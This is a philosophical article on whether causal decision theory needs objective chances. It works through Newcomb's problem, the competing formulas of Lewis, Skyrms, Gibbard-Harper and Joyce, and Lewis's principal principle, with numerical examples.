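# Whether causal decision theory needs objective chances, and whether learned agents can do without them

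## Causal choice, degrees of belief and chance

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the value of the results the agent can expect them to cause. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent would expect if it learned that it performs them.

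Several of the best-known statements of CDT weigh outcomes by their objective chances, meaning how likely each outcome would actually be if the agent performed the act. It is not obvious that CDT is justified in using these chances, or that it can work without them. Some philosophers doubt that a world with deterministic physics has any chances other than 0 and 1. And a learned agent, whose choices come from training on experience or data, is not given a list of the chances and has whatever expectations its training produced.

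### A bet on a coin

Suppose a ticket costs $6 and pays $10 if a certain coin lands heads on its next toss. Two kinds of probability bear on whether to buy it.

One is the buyer's credence in heads, her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends on her information, so two sensible people can have different credences about the same toss. Prices roughly measure it. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* shows that if someone sets her prices by what she expects to get back, her fair price for a bet that pays $1 if a proposition is true equals her credence in it. With a credence of 0.5 in heads, she would pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if the coin lands heads.

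The other is the chance of heads, which is how likely the coin is to land heads at a given time, whatever anyone believes about it. A buyer who doesn't know the coin is bent might have a credence of 0.5 in heads when the chance is 0.8. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, argued that science needs both concepts and that neither can replace the other. On his account, chance changes over time. Someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork might have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon, a 26% chance at 11:30 after some bad turns, and a 78% chance at 11:45 after some good ones. Chance also differs from frequency, since a coin with a 50% chance of heads on every toss can land heads 60 times in 100.

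To decide about the ticket, the buyer works out the expected utility of each option. Utility is a measure of how much she values an outcome. She multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility and her credence in heads is 0.5, buying comes to

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1,

because she gains $4 on heads and loses $6 on tails. Declining comes to 0, so she should decline. No single ticket will ever cost her exactly $1, of course. The −1 is roughly what she would lose per ticket over a long run of such purchases.

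Dollars are only a stand-in for utility. If the $6 is her bus fare home on a cold night, losing it may matter far more to her than winning $4, and she could reasonably refuse the ticket even with a high credence in heads. Discussions of Newcomb's problem usually ignore this and measure payoffs in dollars.

Buying the ticket doesn't affect the coin, so the same credence in heads can be used for both options. In many other choices, the act affects how likely the outcomes are. A standard example is a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and concludes that she should not study. She has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. In Schwarz's version, from the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. If she studies, passing has a utility of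 1 and failing has a utility of −8. If she doesn't, the utilities are 5 and −2. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

So the probability in the sum has to be the probability of an outcome *if* the agent performs the act, and decision theorists disagree about how to read that "if". On the evidential reading, it is the agent's credence in the outcome given the news that she performs the act. This is measured by the conditional probability, which is the probability of act and outcome together divided by the probability of the act. On the causal reading, the probability should reflect only what the act would do towards producing the outcome. The two readings agree for the student, but they differ when one event is a sign of another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a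 simple example. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time too, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and her credence that the forecast was right is 0.99 conditional on either choice.

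| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box holds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT weights each payoff by the agent's credence that she will get it, given her choice. She should be 99% confident that the million is there if she learns that she takes one box, and 99% confident that it isn't if she learns that she takes both.

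One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected value here, and it would still have the higher one if the predictor were far less accurate. The two expected values are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, so EDT favours one-boxing with any predictor more accurate than that, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

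Under CDT, by contrast, the agent should use the same credence, *q*, that the million is in the opaque box when she calculates the value of each option. Her choice cannot change what is in the box, because the predictor filled it or left it empty before she chose.

One box: *q* × $1,000,000

Two boxes: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, the expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of *q*. An agent who is nearly sure that she will take one box may have a *q* of 0.99, and then compares $990,000 with $991,000. If she is nearly sure that she will take both, *q* may be 0.01, and she compares $10,000 with $11,000. CDT uses the same *q* to evaluate both options, whereas the evidential sum lets *q* vary with the option and so compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing.

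J. Dmitri Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that under CDT you should do your best to improve the world you find yourself in, while under EDT you should give yourself good news about it. One-boxing is excellent news, but it does nothing to put a million dollars in a box. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of his 1981 paper, complained that the noncausal theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news".

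Defenders of one-boxing reply that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, so an agent who wants money should take one. Two-boxers answer that one-boxers who get rich do so because the opaque box already held the million, and that they took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000. Schwarz adds the case of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so it seems odd for her to do the opposite.

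The same structure appears in less fanciful cases. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and that smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking might have a credence of 0.8 in cancer given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. With a utility of −10 for cancer and 1 for the pleasure of smoking, the evidential sum is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. The causal sum is 1 higher for smoking, since abstaining wouldn't change her genes. Some defenders of EDT use the tickle defence to deny that the two rules conflict here. They argue that the smoker can already feel the desire, and that once she has taken it into account, acting on it provides no further evidence about the gene. This defence depends on agents knowing their own motives well, and critics such as Lewis pointed out that a theory of rational choice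 should also cover agents who don't.

The argument over Newcomb's problem has lasted more than fifty years, but whether CDT is right is a separate question from what it needs. The causal calculation in Newcomb's problem bears on the second question because it involves no chances. Given what is in the opaque box, each choice leads to a definite amount of money, so the only probabilities required are credences about the box. The case is harder if someone will toss the coin only when the buyer takes the $6 ticket. If she declines, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed, and so nothing for her to be uncertain about in the way she can be uncertain about the contents of a box. There may still be a fact about what its chance of landing heads would have been, and this is the main attraction of including chances in the theory.

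### What "needs chances" could mean

Someone who says that CDT needs objective chances could be making a claim about the theory's formula, about the world, or about the agent.

The claim about the formula is that every adequate statement of the causal rule must mention chance. Existing versions differ on this, and Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces the differences to how much each author took to be settled about what would happen if the agent acted. Robert Stalnaker, and after him Allan Gibbard and William Harper, assumed that for every act there is a definite outcome that would follow. Their formula uses the agent's credences in statements of the form "if I did this, that would happen", and does not mention chance. Lewis and Brian Skyrms assumed only that each outcome would have a definite chance, and they built their theories on those chances.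 The older formula does not show that CDT can do without chance, because its "if" statements may themselves need explaining, and Skyrms explained the probabilities of such statements in terms of chances.

The claim about the world is that CDT gives sensible guidance only if some events have chances strictly between 0 and 1. Many philosophers think that a deterministic world has no such events. On their view, a coin's chance of landing heads is already 1 if it will land heads and 0 if it won't. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* argues instead that intermediate chances are compatible with deterministic physics.

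A formula that mentions chance can still work even if the first group is right. Suppose the ticket buyer is certain that the coin's chance of heads is either 1 or 0, and has a credence of 0.62 that it is 1. Averaging the two possible chances by her credence in each gives 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 0 = 0.62. Her expected payout is $6.20, which is 20 cents more than the ticket's price. The only uncertainty in this calculation is her own. So a formula might have to mention chance even in a world where every chance is 0 or 1, and the claim about the world needs a further argument.

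An agent can follow the causal rule without knowing the chances or having any access to them, even though the formula contains them. She can have credences about chances, just as she has credences about the weather. In Lewis's example, the agent does not know a coin's chance of heads and divides her belief among three hypotheses about it.

| Hypothesis about the chance of heads | Her credence in it | Product |
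|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 13.5% |
| 35% | 22% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 51% | 40.8% |

The products add up to 62%, and Lewis held that this should be her credence in heads, relying on a rule linking credence to chance that he named the principal principle. The ticket is again worth $6.20 to her, because her credence is the same as that of the buyer who thought the chance must be 0 or 1. Yet she does not know the chance of heads, and 62% is not among the values she takes seriously.

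Her ignorance can still lose her money. If the true chance is 35%, tickets like this one return $3.50 on average, and she has paid $6. But a rule of rational choice has to work from the agent's point of view, and buying the ticket is the best act given what she believes, even when it isn't the best act given all the facts.

So to apply the formula herself, the agent needs only some spread of credence over what the chances might be, not knowledge of them. This is easier to assume of a person who understands what a biased coin is than of a learned agent that has only an overall expectation for each act and no separate opinions about chance. "Access" is also a looser word than "knowledge". It might mean that the agent's evidence bears on the chances at all, or that her credences would approach them given enough experience. An agent could meet either condition and still be wrong about the coin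 in front of her.

The following sections assess the three claims separately, because establishing or refuting one need not affect the other two.

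## Where chance enters the formulas

The claim about the formula is the easiest of the three to check, because philosophers have proposed only a few formulas for CDT. A single decision is enough to compare them.

A machine has a button that costs $10 to press and may pay out $100. The machine also sometimes pays out $100 when nobody presses the button. The agent knows that the machine is one of two models, and her credence in each is 0.5. If she presses, she has a good chance of winning on hypothesis K1 and a poor chance on K2.

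| | Chance of winning on K1 | Chance of winning on K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Don't press | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With dollars again standing in for utility, winning is worth 90 to her if she presses and 100 if she doesn't. Failing to win is worth −10 if she presses and 0 if she doesn't.

### Credence in counterfactuals

The oldest formula grew out of a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker made in a letter to Lewis in 1972. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed it from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. The answers are counterfactuals, statements of the form "if A were done, O would happen", which philosophers write as A □→ O. The formula weights each outcome by the agent's credence in the matching counterfactual:

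U₁(A) = Σₒ Cr(A □→ O) × V(O)

A is an act, O is a possible outcome, Cr is the agent's credence, and V(O) is how much she values O. The sign Σₒ means that she adds up the products for all outcomes.

The formula does not mention causes, so its advice depends on how the agent reads the "if". Gallow gives the example of someone who took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, faced a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. It can sound true that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have got the million. It can also sound true that if she had done so, the prediction would have been the same and she would have got nothing. CDT needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever it influences. Gibbard and Harper also used such conditionals to define causal independence. As Dorst states the definition in *Counterfactuals and Causal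 Decision Theory*, a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts when "it would hold if the agent did the first" and "it would hold if the agent did the second" are both true or both false.

Suppose for the moment that there is a definite fact about whether the agent would win if she pressed the button, and another about whether she would win if she didn't. If her credence is 0.5 that she would win by pressing and 0.3 that she would win without pressing, the formula gives:

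Press: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−10) = 40

Don't press: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30

She should press, and no chances have come into the calculation. But it relies on the assumption of a definite outcome for every act, which Gallow calls counterfactual determinacy. An untossed coin shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose a ticket costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and the seller will toss the coin only if someone buys the ticket. A buyer is bound to lose either $99 or $100. If nothing settles how the coin would have landed, however, it is false that she would lose $99 and also false that she would lose $100. An agent who recognises this has zero credence in both counterfactuals, so the value of buying is

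0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0.

Declining is also worth 0, so the formula permits her to buy a ticket that can only lose her money. Similarly, if there is no fact about whether she would win by pressing the button, the formula values pressing it at 0 instead of 40.

A defender of the formula might answer that the coin would surely land either heads or tails. That may be right, but the formula needs a credence in each half of that claim. Under supervaluationism, one approach to vague and unsettled statements, a statement is true if it is true however the open questions are settled. "It would land heads or it would land tails" passes this test, but neither half passes it alone.

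### Credence in dependency hypotheses

Lewis needed only definite chances, not definite outcomes. His formula replaces counterfactuals about outcomes with dependency hypotheses, maximally specific propositions about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts:

U₂(A) = Σₖ Cr(K) × V(AK)

K is a dependency hypothesis, and V(AK) is the value the agent expects if she does A and K is true. More generally, V(X) is the average value of the possible worlds, weighted by her credence in each world given X. Lewis builds causation into the theory "at the level of state-spaces", as *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* puts it, since each K describes what the agent can influence and is itself outside her influence.

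In the button example, K1 and K2 are the dependency hypotheses. Pressing is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70 if K1 is true and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × (−10) = 10 if K2 is true.

Press: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40

Don't press: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 30

The evidential formula differs from Lewis's only in its weights, which are Cr(K | A), the agent's credence in K given that she does A, instead of Cr(K). Suppose the manufacturer made the K2 model more tempting, in a way customers don't notice. Pressing is then evidence of K2, and the agent's credence in K1 given that she presses might be only 0.3. Under EDT, pressing is worth 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 10 = 28. Not pressing is still worth 30, because the chance of winning without pressing is the same on both models. So she should press under CDT but not under EDT, even though pressing has the same value on each model under both rules.

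U₂ explicitly contains only credences and values. Chance enters at two points, and one is the content of the dependency hypotheses. Lewis took each hypothesis to be a set of counterfactuals about chance, one for each act, and called such a set a probabilistic full pattern. K1, for example, amounts to "if she pressed, the chance of winning would be 0.8, and if she didn't, it would be 0.3".

The other place where chance enters is the step from K1 to the value 70. V is defined in terms of the agent's credence that she will win, given that she presses and K1 is true, but the calculation used the chance, 0.8, instead. The principal principle allows this substitution as long as she has no inadmissible evidence, such as a reliable tip about the result.

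Lewis's main thesis was that agents should maximise U₂. He made a separate claim, which he called his subsidiary thesis, that dependency hypotheses are exactly the probabilistic full patterns. Gallow quotes him as advancing this second thesis "much more tentatively". One can therefore accept Lewis's rule of choice and reject his account of what the hypotheses are about.

Brian Skyrms used a closely related formula but described the hypotheses differently. He thought ordinary counterfactuals were too ambiguous to build on. In his version, each K specifies the factors that affect the outcome but that the agent can't influence when she decides, such as which model of machine she is facing. Together, K and the act determine a chance for each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes out his sum in two stages. The agent first averages over the possible outcomes under each K, then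 averages the results, weighted by her credence in each K. In the button example, the first stage again gives 70 and 10, and the second gives 40.

Skyrms's thesis, as philosophers now call it, also gives a meaning to the older formula's counterfactuals. It says that the agent's credence in "if I did A, C would happen" equals the chance she expects C to have, given that she does A and given the factors outside her influence. Her credence that she would win by pressing is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and U₁ gives 40 without needing a definite outcome. The thesis also handles the absurd ticket, since buying it is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5 if the coin is fair. But the thesis makes the chance-free formula work by putting chance into the meaning of "if".

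Skyrms's hypotheses can be more detailed than Lewis's without changing the sum. Suppose the agent divides K1 by whether the machine's serial number is odd or even, with credences of 0.2 and 0.3. Pressing is worth 70 in both cases, and 0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 70 = 0.5 × 70. Gallow proves that this holds whenever the act and the hypothesis fix the chances and the agent's credences match those chances. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, also treats the two theories as formally equivalent. He prefers Skyrms's version and derives its credences and utilities from conditions on rational preference.

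### Imaging

Howard Sobel and James Joyce start from possible worlds instead of a list of hypotheses. Their method, imaging, is easiest to understand by comparing it with conditional probability. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 that she will press and, as before, pressing is a sign of K2.

| | Credence now | Credence given that she presses | Credence imaged on pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
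| K1, and she presses | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| K2, and she presses | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| K1, and she doesn't press | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| K2, and she doesn't press | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

To find her credence given that she presses, the agent crosses out the last two rows and scales up the first two until they add up to 1. To image on pressing, she moves the credence in each of the last two rows to the row that would have been true if she had pressed. Pressing doesn't change the model, so the 0.35 in the third row goes to the first row and the 0.15 in the fourth goes to the second. Each model ends up with the credence it had at the start.

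Formally, an imaging function takes a possible world *w* and an act A, and returns a probability distribution, *w*ᴬ, over worlds in which the agent does A. Averaging these distributions by the agent's credence in each world gives her credence imaged on A:

Crᴬ(X) = Σ Cr(*w*) × *w*ᴬ(X), summing over all worlds *w*

Joyce calls Crᴬ a causal probability function. The value of an act is then

U₃(A) = Σ Crᴬ(*w*) × V(*w*), again summing over all worlds.

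Chance enters with the interpretation of *w*ᴬ; the definitions themselves don't mention it either. For Sobel, *w*ᴬ(C) = 0.8 means that at world *w*, if the agent did A, C might happen, with a chance of 0.8. On that reading, imaging on pressing gives winning a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and pressing is worth 40.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, shows that Lewis's formula and Sobel's have the same structure. Both take the agent's credence in each world and divide it among worlds in which she does the act. Sobel divides it according to the conditional chances at the original world, and Lewis according to her credences given the act and the dependency hypothesis that is true there. The results match if her credences match the chances. They can differ if she is certain that the chance of winning is 0.5 but has a hunch that she will win, because the hunch affects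 only Lewis's sum. Lewis set such cases aside, unsure what a rational agent should do in them.

Rabinowicz had pressed Lewis on other differences in the early 1980s. Sobel's hypotheses cover how everything depends on the act, including things the agent doesn't care about, so they can't be the same as Lewis's. Lewis answered in a letter that he could equally have used the fuller hypotheses, since the extra detail would not change the value of any act, and Rabinowicz accepted this. Rabinowicz considers a second objection more serious. The chance an outcome would have had if the agent had done A might be defined even at a world where the true hypothesis is incompatible with her doing A. Her credence in the outcome given A and that hypothesis would then be undefined. Lewis's formula avoids this difficulty only by assuming that every act is compatible with every dependency hypothesis, and that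 the agent never rules out any combination of the two entirely.

### When the formulas agree

Gallow collects the proofs that connect the formulas. Each has conditions.

| Formulas | Sufficient conditions for agreement |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals (U₁) and dependency hypotheses (U₂) | Each act has a definite outcome that would follow. An outcome consists of an act and a state of the world, and settles everything the agent cares about. "S would happen" is the same claim as "S would have a chance of 1". The dependency hypotheses are combinations of such counterfactuals. |
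| Lewis's and Skyrms's versions of U₂ | The act and the hypothesis together fix the chances. The agent's credences match those chances. One set of hypotheses subdivides the other. |
| Dependency hypotheses (U₂) and imaging (U₃) | Each outcome would have a definite chance if the act were done. Imaging follows those chances. The agent obeys the principal principle and has no inadmissible evidence. |

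Lewis would not have accepted that "S would happen" is always equivalent to "S would have a chance of 1". In the letter to Rabinowicz, he considers an indeterministic world in which someone will toss a fair coin and it will land heads. He holds that the coin would land heads if tossed, although the chance of heads is only 50%. The proof avoids the problem because it assumes that, for every act, some state would have a chance of 1.

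Joyce doubted the condition that each outcome would have a definite chance. He asked his readers to imagine having one more child than they ever actually will, and to say what the chance is that she would grow up to be a dentist. He answered that there is no such chance, because the actual facts don't make any figure reasonable. Lewis had noticed that his theory might differ from Sobel's in a case like this, and proposed to deal with the difference if such a case came up. Joyce thought one had, and preferred Sobel's approach.

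Joyce's own requirement is weaker. The probability of C imaged on A must be at least the chance that the agent expects C to have if she does A, and at most 1 minus the chance she expects C's failure to have. Possibilities with no definite chance contribute nothing to either expectation. Suppose the agent at the button has a credence of 0.35 in K1, 0.35 in K2, and 0.3 that there is no definite chance that she would win by pressing. The lower limit is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.35. Her expected chance of not winning is also 0.35, so the upper limit is 0.65. The value of pressing could then be anything from 25 to 55. Not pressing is still worth 30 if its chance of winning is 0.3 in all three cases, so her beliefs about chance don't determine whether she should press.

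In such a case she needs a causal expectation that beliefs about chance can't provide. This counts against the claim that every adequate formula must mention chance, since U₃ still applies once she has an imaged probability. But U₃ doesn't determine where in the range that probability should lie. Joyce also allowed that one might explain causal probabilities in several ways, including through chances, though he preferred counterfactuals.

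### Is the counterfactual formula a rival to CDT?

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that "counterfactual decision theory" differs from CDT "properly so-called" and is better. He prefers the theory U₁ and is attracted to the view that there is always a fact about what the outcome would be if an option were chosen. Gallow replies that U₁ is a version of CDT, and that all of CDT's founders accepted some counterfactual formulation of it. According to Gallow, Hedden has three objections to CDT.

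In one example, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock theirs aside and break the window, but throwing will take some effort. Every version of CDT correctly implies that you have no reason to throw. Hedden thinks this verdict fits badly with the idea of judging acts by how likely they are to cause good results, because your throw *would* cause the window to break. Gallow answers that CDT is about influence, and that although your throw would cause the breakage, it makes no difference to whether the window breaks. He admits that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes described the theory more loosely.

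Lewis's formula for CDT counts the value of acts that someone values for their own sake, because it uses V(AK), the value of the act together with the hypothesis. Hedden suggests that CDT would ignore the value of such an act, since an act can't cause itself. In his example, you like walking and would rather have cake than jello at dinner, which is already prepared. If a walk and cake are each worth 2, jello is worth 0, and cake and jello are equally likely, going for a walk comes to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, while staying at home comes to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

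The remaining objection is harder to answer. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. Suppose you are almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +$1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | +$10 | −$1 |

If you take A, Q is almost certainly true and you win $1. If you take B, Q must be false and you lose $1. Hedden argues that CDT nevertheless forbids A, because Q is outside your control and B pays more whether Q is true or false. Gallow points out that you can't take B while Q is true. Q therefore can't be one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which must be compatible with every act.

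The right bet then depends on what would have been different if you had chosen otherwise. If the past would have differed in some microscopic way, every version of CDT recommends A. If instead the past would have been the same and the laws would have failed briefly, Lewis's formula values A at 11*p* − 10 and B at −1, where *p* is your credence that you will take A. It recommends A only if *p* is above 9/11. This is awkward because the formula recommends B to someone who expects to take B. But U₁ recommends the same bets if it uses the same counterfactuals, so the case is no reason to prefer Hedden's theory to Lewis's.

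After Gallow's replies, the two theories differ in little but name, and Hedden calls his objection to Joyce's theory terminological. One real difference concerns chance. Hedden holds that if there is sometimes no fact about what the outcome of a choice would be, there will sometimes be no fact about its exact chance either. For such cases he suggests using either imaging or dependency hypotheses that specify whatever is counterfactually independent of the choice. He thinks outcomes are always definite, and if so, U₁ needs no chances. But if outcomes are sometimes indefinite and he is right that exact chances are then sometimes missing too, Lewis's formula cannot always replace U₁.

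### One number for each act and outcome

When the conditions for Lewis's formula do hold, it needs surprisingly little information about chance. Suppose the agent obeys the principal principle and has no inadmissible evidence, and that each outcome O settles everything she cares about. Write chᴬᴷ(O) for the chance O would have if she did A and K were true. Her credence in O given A and K equals this chance, so

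U₂(A) = Σₖ Cr(K) × Σₒ chᴬᴷ(O) × V(O).

The value of an outcome doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true, so she can do the additions in the other order:

U₂(A) = Σₒ [ Σₖ Cr(K) × chᴬᴷ(O) ] × V(O)

The expression in square brackets is the expected chance of O if she does A. It is a single number for each act and outcome, and only these numbers and her values affect the result. The expected chance of winning is 0.5 if she presses and 0.3 if she doesn't. As with the ticket buyers earlier, pressing is therefore also worth 40 to an agent who is certain that the chance is 0.5, and to one who divides her credence equally between chances of 0 and 1.

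These agents make the same choice now, but they learn differently. Suppose each presses and wins, that the chance is the same on every press, and that pressing is not itself evidence about the machine. The agent who began with equal credence in K1 and K2 should now have a credence of 0.8 in K1. Her expected chance of winning on the next press rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The agent who was certain the chance was 0.5 stays at 0.5, and the one who thought it was 0 or 1 is now sure of winning. So an agent's overall probability of winning is enough for one choice, but it doesn't determine how she should revise that probability afterwards.

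Armendt observes that people can have useful credences about what will follow an act without knowing much about the causal structure behind it, since they may have watched repeated trials or just have a hunch. This doesn't show that an agent could have the number 0.5 without beliefs about chance, because these credences are conditional on the act, the kind that EDT uses. If pressing is a sign of K2, the agent's credence that she will win given that she presses is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If she watched many customers like herself press the button, she would probably see about 38% of them win, because most of them would be playing the K2 model. That figure is accurate, but it gives pressing a value of 28, while CDT gives it 40.

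She can still get to 0.5 without mentioning chance. She can think of the two models as generous and stingy, with a credence in winning of 0.8 conditional on pressing a generous machine and 0.2 conditional on pressing a stingy one. Weighting these by her credence of 0.5 in each model gives 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as Lewis's, but the 0.8 and 0.2 are now her own credences, so she needs no view about whether the machine has objective chances.

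She does need the right set of hypotheses. If she lumped the two models together, U₂ would have only one term and give pressing a value of 28, as EDT does. Lewis and Skyrms can use chance to tell when the hypotheses are detailed enough. Once the act and the hypothesis fix the chances, and her credences match them, further detail makes no difference to the sum. An agent with no beliefs about chance needs some other reason to think distinguishing the two models is enough. She also has to believe that pressing the button doesn't change which model she is playing, which is a belief about causes, even if not about chances.

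## How chance guides belief and choice

The expected chances in Lewis's formula depend on the principal principle. Lewis stated it in 1980 and thought it captured everything we know about chance.

### The principal principle

The principle applies to initial credences, which are those someone could reasonably start with before she had any evidence. Her later credences are her initial ones conditional on everything she has learned. Let Cr₀ be her initial credences, *t* a time, X the proposition that the chance of an outcome O at *t* is *x*, and E any evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at *t*. Then

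Cr₀(O | XE) = *x*.

Suppose someone is going to toss a coin at noon, and the agent is certain that its chance of landing heads will be 50%. Her credence in heads should be 0.5. During the morning she learns that the coin is unevenly weighted, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. If she stays certain that the chance is 50%, her credence in heads should stay at 0.5, because this evidence is relevant to the toss only through what it shows about the chance. (She probably shouldn't stay certain, but her mistake would be in her beliefs about the chance.) In the afternoon, a reliable witness tells her that the coin landed heads. Her credence should now be close to 1, even though she still thinks that the chance just before noon was 50%.

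The witness's report is inadmissible evidence because it bears on the outcome directly rather than through the chance. Lewis did not define admissibility, but he suggested that two kinds of information are generally admissible at *t*: facts about history up to *t*, and facts about how chances depend on history. Some evidence must be admissible for the principle ever to apply, but admitting all evidence would make it inconsistent, because E could then be the fact that the coin landed heads.

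The time matters because information can be admissible at one time and not at another. In Lewis's labyrinth, the proposition that the walker's chance of reaching the centre will have fallen to 26% by 11:30 is about chance, but it is inadmissible at 11:00 because it implies that she will take some bad turns. The proposition that her chance would be 26% *if* she were at a certain fork at 11:30 is admissible. Lewis also used the principle to conclude that the past is no longer chancy. Once the coin has landed heads, that fact is history and therefore admissible, so the chance that it landed heads is 1.

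The principle does not require anyone's credence to equal the actual chance, so it has no quarrel with the buyer who didn't know that her coin was bent. What it constrains is her credence in heads *given* that the chance is 0.8. If she is unsure of the chance, her overall credence follows in two steps:

Cr(O) = Σₓ Cr(the chance of O is *x*) × Cr(O | the chance of O is *x*)

= Σₓ Cr(the chance of O is *x*) × *x*

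The first line is true of any probabilities. The second uses the principal principle, which makes her credence in O equal to the expected chance of O, as in the earlier coin example, where the expected chance was 62%.

The principle also affects how she learns about chances. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses, that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 on every toss and that it is 0.8 on every toss. She then sees 8 heads in 10 tosses. The chance of exactly 8 heads is about 0.044 under the first hypothesis and 0.302 under the second, so by the principle those should have been her credences in that result given each hypothesis. Her credence in the second hypothesis therefore rises to 0.302 / (0.302 + 0.044), or about 0.87, and her credence in heads on the next toss rises from 0.65 to about 0.76.

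### From dependency hypotheses to numbers

In Lewis's version of CDT, the agent needs a value for each act A combined with each dependency hypothesis K. If every outcome settles everything she cares about, that value is

V(AK) = Σₒ Cr(O | AK) × V(O).

The principal principle lets her replace Cr(O | AK) with the chance, chᴬᴷ(O). K includes the claim that if she did A, O would have a certain chance, say 0.8, so given that K is true and she does A, the chance of O is 0.8. If A, K and the rest of her evidence are admissible, her credence in O given all of them must also be 0.8. This is why a 0.8 chance of winning was given a weight of 0.8 in the button example.

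The relevant chance must be the chance after she has acted. Suppose K1 is true and, before she decides, there is a 50% chance that she will press the button. Her chance of winning at that point is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, which doesn't help evaluate either option.

The substitution also assumes that she doesn't care about the chances themselves. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *How Valuable are Chances?*, call a closely related assumption Chance Neutrality. Under this assumption, once we take it as given that something is true, or that it is false, its chance of being true should make no practical difference. They prove that Chance Neutrality and the principal principle together entail Linearity, the central thesis of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory. Under Linearity, the value of a prospect is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. A mother with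 one toy and two children may violate Chance Neutrality, because she may want each child to have had a fair chance of getting the toy, whichever child gets it. To apply Lewis's formula to her choice, we would have to describe the outcomes in more detail, distinguishing "the older child gets the toy after a fair draw" from "the older child gets the toy".

### Chances that depend on the whole of history

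Lewis was attracted to a Humean view of chance, on which the full pattern of particular events, past and future, determines the chances. He saw in 1980 that this view conflicts with his principle.

The conflict appears even in a very small world. Suppose its history consists of four coin tosses, and the chance of heads on each toss is the proportion of the four that land heads. The first toss has landed heads. Let T be the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 1/2.

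| Heads in the last three tosses | Chance of this according to T | Proportion of heads in all four | Is T true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 3/8 | 3/4 | No |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 | Yes |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | No |

If T is true, the chance of three more heads is 1/8, so by the principal principle the agent's credence in that outcome, given T, should be 1/8. But three more heads would make T false, so her credence in them given T has to be 0. Philosophers call a future like this an undermining future. Equating chance with frequency is crude, but other Humean accounts have the same problem. *Chance Debugged* (2021) illustrates it with the half-life of tritium.

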